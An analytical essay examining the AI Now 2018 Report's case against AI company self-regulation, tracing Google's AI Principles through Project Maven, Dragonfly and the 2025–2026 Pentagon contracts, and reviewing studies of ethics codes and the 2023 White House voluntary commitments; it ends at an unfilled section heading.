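# The AI Now 2018 Report and Its Case Against Self-Regulation by AI Companies

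## What the report argued and recommended

In December 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, published its third annual report on the social effects of artificial intelligence. Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018), in *AI Now Report 2018*, argued that publishing ethics principles would not make technology companies accountable for their AI systems, and that governments, outside experts and the companies' own workers would have to help hold them accountable. They wrote mainly about the United States.

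Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, two of the report's ten authors, founded and led the AI Now Institute. They had co-chaired its first symposium with the Obama White House in July 2016, and the institute opened the following year. The other eight authors worked at the institute. Whittaker and Crawford also had jobs in the industry they were criticising, Whittaker at Google and Crawford at Microsoft Research. The report discloses in an endnote that Whittaker helped organise a walkout of 20,000 Google employees in November 2018.

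The AI Now 2018 Report drew on controversies from that year. Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users for political advertising. Facebook also faced a large data breach, lawsuits over discrimination and accusations of inciting ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. Journalists revealed that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon drone-surveillance programme. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had altered its risk-assessment software so that it recommended detention for every immigrant in custody. In Britain, officials relying on a voice-recognition system meant to detect immigration fraud cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error. Leaked documents showed that IBM's Watson had recommended unsafe cancer treatments. When the AI Now Institute (2018) announced the report, it said the core question in all these cases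 was who is responsible when AI systems harm people.

### Accountability, principles and rules

Accountability here means that outsiders can find out what a company decided, judge the decision, and have it reversed or penalised. Whittaker and colleagues do not formally define the term, but they imply a similar meaning when they ask who is responsible for a harm, how people can understand it and how they can remedy it. They use "accountability gap" for the distance between the people who build and profit from AI systems and the people who are harmed by them and have no means of redress. They attribute the gap to several causes, including a lack of regulation, a concentrated industry, weak governance inside companies and corporate secrecy.

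The AI Now 2018 Report illustrates the accountability gap with the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. She signed up for a disability programme in Arkansas in 2008, and a nurse allotted her 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the state's assessor used a proprietary algorithm that set her hours with no explanation. AI Now had studied five groups of lawsuits over similar government systems, and in many of the cases no official could explain the automated decision, correct an error in it or audit the results.

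Companies and governments can control such systems in several ways, some more binding than others. Ethics principles are published statements of the values and limits that a company or profession says will guide its work. A voluntary commitment is a more specific public promise, often made jointly with a government, that no law enforces. Google's AI Principles of June 2018 include both. "Be socially beneficial" is a principle, while the promise not to build weapons is specific enough to count as a commitment. Self-governance, or self-regulation, is when a company sets, interprets and enforces such rules for itself.

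A binding rule is a law, regulation or court order whose breach carries a penalty. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) notes that US federal law, for example, requires makers of medical devices to keep their design process open to audit. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) adds that law has democratic legitimacy and that the state can enforce it even against very large companies. Opponents of AI legislation say that law changes too slowly to keep up with technology and is too imprecise for complex systems. According to the same work, they had made these objections to European data protection law as well.

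### "Why Ethics is Not Enough"

Ethics principles were multiplying when AI Now's researchers sat down to write. Green (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites an analysis of 36 prominent sets of AI principles which counted two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Whittaker and colleagues explain in section 2.3, "Why Ethics is Not Enough", why this did not reassure them. Laid out as premises, their argument runs:

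1. Nobody outside a company enforces its ethics principles, and the principles give the public neither insight into its decisions nor the power to reverse them.
2. Principles can displace or forestall binding law.
3. They reflect the outlook of the experts who write them.
4. Companies act against them.
5. Market incentives penalise ethical action.

They conclude that society needs external oversight and transparency in addition to ethical norms inside companies.

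The claim that self-regulation lacks enforcement has the strongest support. An outsider can compare a company's decision with its published statements afterwards, but cannot see how the company reached the decision or overturn it. Whittaker and colleagues call this "trust us" self-governance. They cite Lucy Suchman, a scholar of human-computer interaction, who wrote of Google's principles that without "the requisite bodies for deliberation, appeal, and redress" vague injunctions such as "don't be evil" are "vacuous". Suchman had taken a side in the dispute by co-writing an academics' letter against Project Maven, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*.

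But others who read Google's AI principles in 2018 found the same gap. The digital-rights group EFF thought the principles promising enough to recommend that other companies consider similar ones, but objected that Google had not committed to independent review, which would leave the public relying on secret internal processes. The free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, in *Google: New Guiding Principles on AI*, called them a welcome starting point but criticised their vague wording and too little transparency. An article in The Conversation, *Google's new principles on AI need to be better at protecting human rights*, noted that they gave affected people no way to bring a claim.

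All of that concerns one company. Whittaker and colleagues mention that Microsoft, Facebook and the body-camera maker Axon had set up ethics boards, advisers or teams, but they do not examine whether those bodies could stop a product. One of their endnotes cites an April 2018 GeekWire story in which Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, said the company was turning down some sales over AI ethics. If he was right, internal ethics did limit what Microsoft sold to some extent, though the public had only his word for it.

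There is much less evidence for the claim that principles hold off legislation. Critics call the practice ethics washing, which Green describes as embracing the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist regulation without committing to ethical behaviour. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (2021) recounts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's narrower term, "ethics lobbying", for using codes to delay or prevent legislation. Neither term is evidence that the practice occurs. Whittaker and colleagues rely on Wagner's remark in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) that ethics is the "easy" or "soft" option for those unable or unwilling to regulate.

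Wagner's essay makes that remark about policymakers, mainly the European Commission. The Commission had announced that it would base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and Wagner asked why it did not simply call for the Charter to be implemented. Wagner argued that rights turned into guidelines are only "potential" rights, because nobody can claim them in law and the Commission would probably act only after frequent and well-publicised violations. This is a strong criticism of governments that prefer soft measures, but it gives little support to the case against companies that try to head off binding rules. The only company that Wagner shows appealing to ethics is Google DeepMind. At a conference panel, a member of its ethics team stressed how ethical the company was and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without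 a legal basis.

Neither Wagner nor AI Now names a bill that ethics principles stopped. Some companies were asking for regulation at the time. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, for example, had called for government regulation of facial recognition. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) held that ethics principles were playing a fundamental role in how regulation was developing in the EU and the US, which would mean that they helped shape law as well as substituting for it. Whittaker and colleagues claimed only that self-governance has "the potential" to forestall regulation, which the evidence supports.

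The report's account of the outlook of people who write AI principles draws on a critical review by Daniel Greene and two colleagues of prominent ethics statements. They argue that the statements leave ethical judgement to a small group of experts, discuss risks to humanity at large but not to particular groups, and ask how to build AI better but not whether to build it. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) summarises later scholarship that similarly finds that companies favour words like "safety" and "trust" and avoid the language of politics and justice. These studies are good evidence of how principles are worded, but weak evidence of how companies behave. The AI Now report also includes at least one exception to the reliance on experts, a declaration for which the University of Montreal had held open public deliberations.

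The report gives one example of a company acting against its principles. Google had promised not to build technology that contravened human rights, and journalists then revealed that it was developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. This unfinished project is enough to show that publishing a principle doesn't guarantee a company will follow it, but not how often companies break their principles. Whittaker and colleagues probably rely on it too heavily when they call the conduct of companies after writing codes "perhaps the most revealing evidence" of the codes' limits.

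The premise about incentives has the weakest support in the report. Whittaker and colleagues say that Facebook's and Twitter's share prices took a drastic, "if momentary", drop after the companies announced efforts against misinformation and more spending on security and privacy. Their endnote cites two newspaper stories from July 2018, one about Facebook's earnings call and the other about Twitter's loss of a million users. Investors had ordinary commercial reasons to sell in both cases. The ethical measures may have contributed, since deleting fake accounts reduces user numbers, but two brief falls with several possible causes cannot establish that markets penalise ethical action in general. Whittaker and colleagues make a better argument in the introduction, where they describe the pressure on developers to "launch and iterate" and leave social questions to the policy and legal departments.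 That is plausible, though they offer no measurements for it.

The weakness of these other premises matters less than it may seem. If accountability means that outsiders can find out about a company's decisions, judge them and reverse them, then the lack of enforcement is nearly enough by itself to show that ethics principles don't provide it. A document that nobody outside the company can invoke does not hold the company to account, however sincerely its managers follow it. The remaining premises bear on the harsher claim that principles do harm or that companies will not keep them, and a reader can wait for better evidence on that claim while accepting the more modest one.

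### What can be said for principles

Whittaker and colleagues concede that ethical initiatives help people develop a shared language for social and political concerns, teach employees and the public about particular risks, and supply statements against which anyone can later judge a company's actions. Google's earlier commitments, for example, allowed human rights organisations to accuse it of breaking its word over Dragonfly. A commentary in Lawfare goes further, arguing that even lip service to principles is better than silence, which it says amounts to disavowing them.

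In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies use ethical language as a screen, but also faults their critics for "ethics bashing", which means reducing ethics and moral philosophy to things like ethics boards and self-governance schemes, and then dismissing them all. Bietti attributes this habit to three misunderstandings: that ethics is a communications strategy, that it is an alternative to political representation and organising, and that moral philosophy is ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical handling. Bietti sees ethics as a mode of inquiry for weighing competing policies. It does not favour self-regulation, and a person can conclude through moral reasoning that a statute is necessary.

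The title of section 2.3 invites this criticism, since it uses "ethics" for what companies publish under that name. The text mostly escapes it. Whittaker and colleagues complain that corporate codes avoid "fundamental ethical and political questions" about whether to build a system, and that is a demand for more ethics in Bietti's sense. Wagner too wants better ethics, and proposes minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously:

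- early and regular participation by those it affects
- independent outside oversight
- transparent decisions
- a stable and justified list of standards
- no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with existing law

On EFF's reading, Google's principles would have failed at least the test of outside oversight.

Critics' trust in law also calls for caution. In *Technology Ethics in Action*, Salomé Viljoen argues that law, much like ethics, is contested, and that it helped produce the crises in technology that people now want it to solve. AI Now's researchers had seen an example in the lawsuits they studied, where trade secret law was among the protections that shielded automated decisions from almost every challenge.

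The most practical defence of principles came from a paper by Raji and colleagues, eight of whose nine authors worked at Google. They concede that AI principles are vague and provide little accountability, but in the absence of more formal standards they propose using them as a "North Star" for internal audits, in which a dedicated team of employees checks a product before its release. The audit has five stages. The team first sets the scope by reviewing the intended use and confirming which principles apply. It then maps the people involved and the ways the system might fail, collects the documents on data and models, and tests the system, partly by trying to make it fail. Finally, it compares the results with the principles and plans how to reduce the risks.

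Raji and colleagues work this through for an imaginary consultancy with five principles and two imaginary clients. One client wants a photo booth that detects smiles. The audit finds that the software performs worse for some groups, which violates the fairness principle, and the engineers might retrain it on more varied faces. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family, and a child may die if the tool misses a case, so the audit might lead the company to stall or cancel the project. One advantage internal auditors have over outsiders is that they can see training data and unfinished models that companies usually guard as trade secrets.

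Raji and colleagues show how a principle can affect a company's work, but they demonstrate their method only on invented cases. They also use accountability in a weaker sense, to mean being answerable for a system, and their auditors report primarily to colleagues. They acknowledge that these auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine and that an audit can turn into reputation management. In the industries they use as models, including aviation, medical devices and finance, internal auditors have the backing of the law. Whittaker and colleagues had argued that ethical codes could help close the gap only if companies built them into the development process and enforceable mechanisms answerable to the public backed them. Internal audit is a serious attempt to meet the first condition. Meeting the second would require an independent audit, in which outsiders see the relevant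 evidence and publish what they find.

### The ten recommendations

The report's recommendations reach well beyond ethics principles. In brief:

1. Governments should regulate AI by expanding the powers of the agencies already responsible for each sector.
2. Governments should regulate facial recognition and affect recognition (software that claims to read emotion or character from a face) stringently.
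3. AI companies should adopt internal accountability structures that go beyond ethics guidelines.
4. Companies that supply AI to government should waive trade secrecy and other legal claims that obstruct auditing.
5. Technology companies should protect conscientious objectors, employees who organise, and whistleblowers.
6. Consumer protection agencies should apply truth-in-advertising laws to AI products.
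7. Technology companies should tackle exclusion and discrimination in their workplaces as well as in recruitment.
8. Anyone assessing an AI system should account for its whole supply chain, including data, energy and labour.
9. Litigation, labour organising and community participation on AI need more funding and support.
10. University AI programmes should expand beyond computer science and engineering.

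Whittaker and colleagues preferred sector-specific regulation, and named the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as useful examples. They rejected a national AI safety body and a general scheme of AI standards and certification because they thought either would struggle to find the expertise that health, education, criminal justice and welfare each demand. Aviation's safety record supports the case for close oversight. Raji and colleagues give a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights, but they also cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX and warn that competing business interests can compromise safety standards even in aviation.

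AI Now still saw a place for self-governance. Its third recommendation was that companies put ordinary employees on the board of directors, set up external ethics advisory boards, arrange independent monitoring, and let outside experts audit key systems and publish the results. The demands of the Google walkout also included a board seat for an employee. The recommendations are in some tension with the report's warning against relying on companies to act ethically of their own accord, because Whittaker and colleagues addressed four of the ten chiefly to companies and proposed no law to compel them. They did see other sources of pressure. Public bodies could refuse to buy from a vendor that would not waive its secrecy claims, and engineers, whose skills gave them considerable bargaining power, could press their employers from inside.

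In 2018 Whittaker and colleagues put government regulation at the top of their recommendations, an emphasis that was new. A year earlier, in *AI Now 2017 Report*, Campolo, Sanfilippo, Whittaker and Crawford (2017) had seen "multiple signs of progress" in ethical codes but doubted that such "soft governance" could work without enforcement that went beyond voluntary cooperation. The last of their ten recommendations was that strong oversight and accountability mechanisms should accompany the codes, and none of the ten asked for new powers for a regulator. The 2018 report repeated the advice on codes and said that companies had rushed to adopt them without the oversight.

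## What became of Google's promises

Whittaker and colleagues relied mainly on Google when they compared ethics principles with conduct, and the company's record since 2018 allows that comparison to cover a longer period. One company's record cannot show how often companies keep their word. Google also drew attention because its staff rebelled in public, and most of the disputes concerned military work, where the customer is a government and the details are secret. The case is more useful for showing who got Google to change course, and how.

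### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google contributed its software framework TensorFlow to Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-surveillance programme, and reportedly planned a system that would let Pentagon analysts click on a building, vehicle or crowd and see everything associated with it, according to VentureBeat. After the news broke in March 2018, employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work. Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments* says more than 4,000 signed. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of workers then resigned, though *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) mentions only "several".

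Google gave way and said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June Pichai published the AI Principles, which set out seven objectives and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
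- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). The existing Maven contract was due to run until 2019, and nobody outside Google could make it say whether the contract complied with its principles. Common Dreams' *Why Project Maven Is the Litmus Test For Google's New Principles* argued that if Maven contravened the principles, Google had no excuse for not cancelling it immediately, and that if Maven complied, the principles must contain fundamental loopholes.

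Even so, Google's employees had ended its part in Maven without the help of any law. In the same year, Google abandoned its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion. Jack Poulson, a former Google research scientist quoted by VentureBeat, credited employee revolts. Alex Turner, who worked at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, until 2026, credits the AI Principles in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). On either account, Google gave up a chance to earn a great deal of money when no regulator had told it to. This is the best evidence in Google's history against the view that only binding rules restrain companies, and it supports the AI Now report's recommendation to protect dissenting employees more than it supports the report's call for regulation.

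### Dragonfly

Google was still working on Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China, when the AI Now report came out in December 2018. Pichai had defended the project as "exploratory", and the company had not explained how it fit its promise on human rights. Later that month, journalists reported that Google had shut down a data-analysis system that Dragonfly's developers relied on, after members of its privacy team complained that colleagues had kept the system secret from them. In July 2019, Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

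The promise on human rights may have contributed to this outcome, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the employees' protests, the bad publicity and the privacy team's objections. Critics could invoke the promise only because someone had leaked the project to the press.

### The advisory council, the walkout and the dismissals

Whittaker and colleagues had recommended external ethics boards, and in March 2019 Google created one. The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had eight members and was meant to ensure that Google's divisions followed the AI Principles. Google dissolved it little more than a week later. Much of the criticism concerned one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had made negative remarks about transgender people. According to VentureBeat, the journalist Kelsey Piper also objected that the council would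 meet only four times a year and had no way to learn in detail what AI work Google was doing. If Piper was right, the council would have fallen well short of what AI Now wanted even if Google had kept it.

A British panel that had done some work advising DeepMind's health business closed soon afterwards. Several of its members told *The Wall Street Journal* that they had not had enough time or information to pursue their questions. In response to such criticism, Google cited its internal reviewers, who regularly assessed new products and deals, and its pledge not to sell general-purpose facial recognition until it had resolved the policy questions.

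The walkout of November 2018 was mainly about sexual harassment. The employees who took part were angry about a reported $90 million payout to Andy Rubin, a former executive accused of sexual misconduct, among other things. The organisers had five demands:

1. an end to forced arbitration in cases of harassment and discrimination
2. a commitment to end inequality in pay and opportunity
3. a public report on sexual harassment at the company
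4. a safe and anonymous process for reporting misconduct
5. a chief diversity officer who answered directly to the chief executive, together with an employee representative on the board

Google gave up forced arbitration within a few months, but it did not put an employee on the board.

In April 2019 Whittaker and another organiser said that Google had retaliated against them. Whittaker alleged that it had pressed her to abandon her work at the AI Now Institute and told her that her role would change dramatically. Google denied retaliating, and Whittaker left that summer. Two of the Google researchers who wrote the internal-audit paper with Raji lost their jobs. Timnit Gebru said Google fired her in December 2020 during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell two months later, citing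 breaches of its code of conduct. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. *AI engineer says Google unfairly sacked him after he protested* (Booth, 2026) reported a legal claim by an engineer whose flyers, handed out at DeepMind's London offices, accused Google of arming forces that were committing genocide.

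The dismissals show how much an employee risked by relying on Google's goodwill, which is why AI Now had asked for explicit protections. They do not prove that Google had a policy of punishing dissent, because Google disputes the protesters' account of several of these cases, and occupying an office is different from raising a concern with a manager.

### The 2025 revision

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Quartz and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google had previously used the phrase about international law and human rights to define something it would not build, but now used it to describe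 an aim of its review process.

Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the reasons that James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave for dropping the pledge. They cited "global competition" for AI leadership in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape" and said they believed democracies should lead the technology's development. A year later, Google (2026) said the update reflected its latest understanding of the opportunities and risks.

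According to Turner, Hassabis has since told staff that the principles "haven't changed" and that Google's test is whether the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. Turner replies that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He is right that the old and new texts differ. Weighing benefits against harms might lead Google to refuse the same projects as before, but outsiders can't check that weighing the way they could check a weapons contract against the old list.

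The 2018 ban covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, has no such purpose, so the company could have argued that selling it to an army complied with the ban. The promise on surveillance would have been harder to get around.

Whittaker and colleagues had warned that companies act against their principles. Google changed its principles on military work first, and five months later it signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) used documents obtained through a lawsuit to show that the four companies had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

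### The Pentagon's terms

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's existing contract ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon gave the company until that Friday to drop those limits, and threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk" if it refused. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the label and ordered the military and defence contractors to stop using the company's products within six months, Nolan reports. Anthropic also lost its $200 million contract, according to Common Dreams. It went to court, and the judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", Turner notes.

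The dispute complicates the AI Now argument in two ways. First, Anthropic kept a limit that no law required, even though this hurt it considerably and both the market and its largest potential customer gave it reasons to yield. It did not oppose military work in general, and had signed the same kind of prototype contract as its rivals. Second, the pressure to abandon the limit came from the government, which Whittaker and colleagues wanted to make the main overseer of AI. They knew that public agencies could misuse AI, but their recommendations do not address a government that punishes a company for being too cautious. The courts protected Anthropic, so law mattered here too, as a restraint on the state.

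News that Google had accepted the Pentagon's terms broke in late April, and on 1 May the department named Google among eight companies whose AI it would use on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The military may use Gemini for any lawful purpose. The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not legally bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published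 only part of it.

Google therefore cannot enforce the limits in its contract. It cannot veto particular uses, and Turner infers that it has little means of learning about them, because the models probably run on military computers with no connection to the company. Congress could pass stricter laws and a court could rule a use illegal, but someone would first have to find out about the use. By the definition used here, the 2026 agreement offers outsiders less accountability than Google's 2018 principles, which already offered little.

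Google defended its position in a memo telling staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. Hassabis argued that the company needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Google told the BBC that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes compliance with its AI Principles. That process sometimes stops a project. Google withdrew a bid for a drone contract in 2026, and even Turner took this as a sign of an ethics review "with teeth". But he objects that reviewers cannot weigh the harms of a contract when they don't know what the customer will do with the product.

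### Protest in 2026

As the agreement neared, employees signed an open letter opposing it and asking Pichai to reject all classified work. Nolan reported close to 600 signatures, while Turner, who signed the letter, reported more than 600. The signatories included at least 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the total later reached about a thousand. That is roughly a quarter of the 2018 figure, from a workforce about twice as large. The researcher also said that many colleagues had never heard of the agreement because Google had not announced it internally, which may partly explain the lower number.

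Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, gave other reasons for the employees' loss of influence. Layoffs had made organising riskier, and managers hoped that AI might replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had also shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, which made it harder for staff to find one another. By 2026 the company could also point out that nearly all its competitors had signed similar contracts.

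The earlier protest still had some effect. *The New York Times* reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had pulled out of Maven, and that their doubts grew when Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The signers included Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had promised in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

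Turner had tried to give Google a better agreement to sign, writing a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a seven-member review body under the chief scientist. Google's cloud division would have had two of the seats, and the body could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days. If management overruled it, an annual report to all AI staff would have disclosed this. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy employees evaluate the plan, and by Turner's account they never did. Turner writes as a disappointed campaigner, but his account is detailed, and he gives Google credit where he thinks it is due.

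Turner resigned after Google signed. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also left over the agreement, saying that management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left in August without publicly linking his decision to the Pentagon. Two more DeepMind employees left in October, according to a BBC article quoted at length in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). One was the researcher Andreas Kirsch, who thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified settings. In the essay "Trust is not Governance", Kirsch had reached the same conclusion as Turner about Hassabis's preference for personal trust and a seat at the table over formal checks.

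The other was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday. Liguori told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life and that colleagues feared retaliation. Google answered that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. These departures had not reversed the agreement by late October.

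Some employees have sought power that does not depend on management's consent. In May 2026, DeepMind staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 people, and were prepared to use a legal process to compel recognition. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, establish an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The last two demands closely match recommendations AI Now made to companies in 2018.

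In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Google's protesters in 2018 had objected to work on drone footage, and they had addressed their petition to Pichai rather than the government.

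## Studies of whether codes and pledges change conduct

### An experiment on a professional code

Google's history cannot show whether a code changes behaviour, because nobody knows what the company would have done without its AI Principles. An experiment can come closer by showing a code to some people and not to others. Whittaker and colleagues cited one such study in 2018 to support their scepticism. That study, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that has had one since 1972.

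The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was built on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. Everyone then responded to the same 11 scenarios, most adapted from dilemmas programmers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. In one scenario, the choice was between copying work data to a personal hard drive to continue at home and staying late at the office.

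The two groups did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The result held when McNamara and colleagues excluded the few students who had hardly looked at the material.

In some scenarios the code could make little difference because nearly everyone gave the same answer. For example, 27 of the 29 students who had seen the code chose to stay late at the office, as did 32 of the 34 who hadn't. Answers differed more on a scenario about collecting user data, where 8 of the 29 picked the first option, compared with 15 of the 34. With groups this small, that difference could reflect either chance or a modest real effect, and McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal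 to ethics, rather than with no mention of ethics.

The result is even weaker evidence about a code that a company builds into its procedures. The participants answered a questionnaire about what they would do. They had no manager pressing them to release a product, and nobody reviewed their choices. If a company checks every product against its principles before launch, as Raji and colleagues proposed, a colleague may delay the work of a developer who ignores the code. These checks could change what the company sells even if reading the code doesn't change how developers think.

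Earlier research was also more favourable to codes than the experiment AI Now cited. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies of simulated decisions in other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Their own data suggested that examples may work better than rules. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and none of them was willing to write software that cheats a test, though some other students were. But McNamara and colleagues had not assigned anyone to learn about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may already be more cautious.

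### What the codes contain

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared the texts of 21 guidelines and recorded which issues each discussed. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. Only two guidelines discussed protection for whistleblowers, and only one discussed the hidden costs of AI, such as energy and the labour of labelling data. Hagendorff counted the AI Now 2018 report as a guideline, and it was the one that discussed hidden costs and one of the two that discussed whistleblowers. The 21 also included a 75-word list of Microsoft principles.

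Hagendorff noticed that the most popular issues were those for which engineers had or could develop technical fixes. A review by Daniel Greene and two colleagues, which AI Now had relied on, found a similar emphasis on better design in "vision statements" for ethical AI.

These counts cover only wording, and 17 guidelines may discuss accountability without giving an outsider any power over a decision. Hagendorff asked whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answered "No, most often not". But he approached the question "from a theoretical perspective" and remarked that hardly anyone had written about how organisations put ethical goals into practice.

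### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

A specific promise is easier to check than a principle. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The signatories said they would keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues.

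Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text, and searched for documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company received one point for an indicator only if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase required. Two researchers scored each case separately. They agreed on 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

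The average score was 53%. Apple had the lowest, 13%, and OpenAI the highest, 83%. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points, as follows:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) | 3 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 of 4 | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 of 2 | 34% |
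| Watermarking and tracing AI content | 4 of 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 55% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% |

OpenAI lost five points because Wang and colleagues found too little evidence that it had a programme to detect insider threats, reported its model's limitations, reported appropriate uses, empowered its trust and safety teams, or helped citizens understand the technology, a point no company earned.

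Companies scored lowest overall on the security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and would let a thief run it. Wang and colleagues give two different averages for this area, apparently because they give Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. Most companies scored zero whichever Palantir score is correct.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish what the companies did, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Other scores are too generous. For example, companies that make no images or audio received full marks for watermarking them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with child-safety organisations, although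 Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which the market rewards anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies were already doing part of what they pledged. The strongest candidates for a real change are agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, giving it direct access to their models for risk assessments. None of the other 14 companies earned the point for sharing information with the government.

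Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and verifiable by the public. For example, six months after signing, each company could publish a report on what it had done. They praised Anthropic for a web page that pairs its commitments with its actions.

A company can also rewrite its own promises, as Google did in 2025. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over whether Anthropic had done something similar. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety, objected that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including delaying a model called Mythos,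 and Mowshowitz agrees that these costs were substantial. Amodei's list is a reason to believe that Anthropic cares about safety, but the objection remains that outsiders cannot rely on a promise the company may withdraw.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

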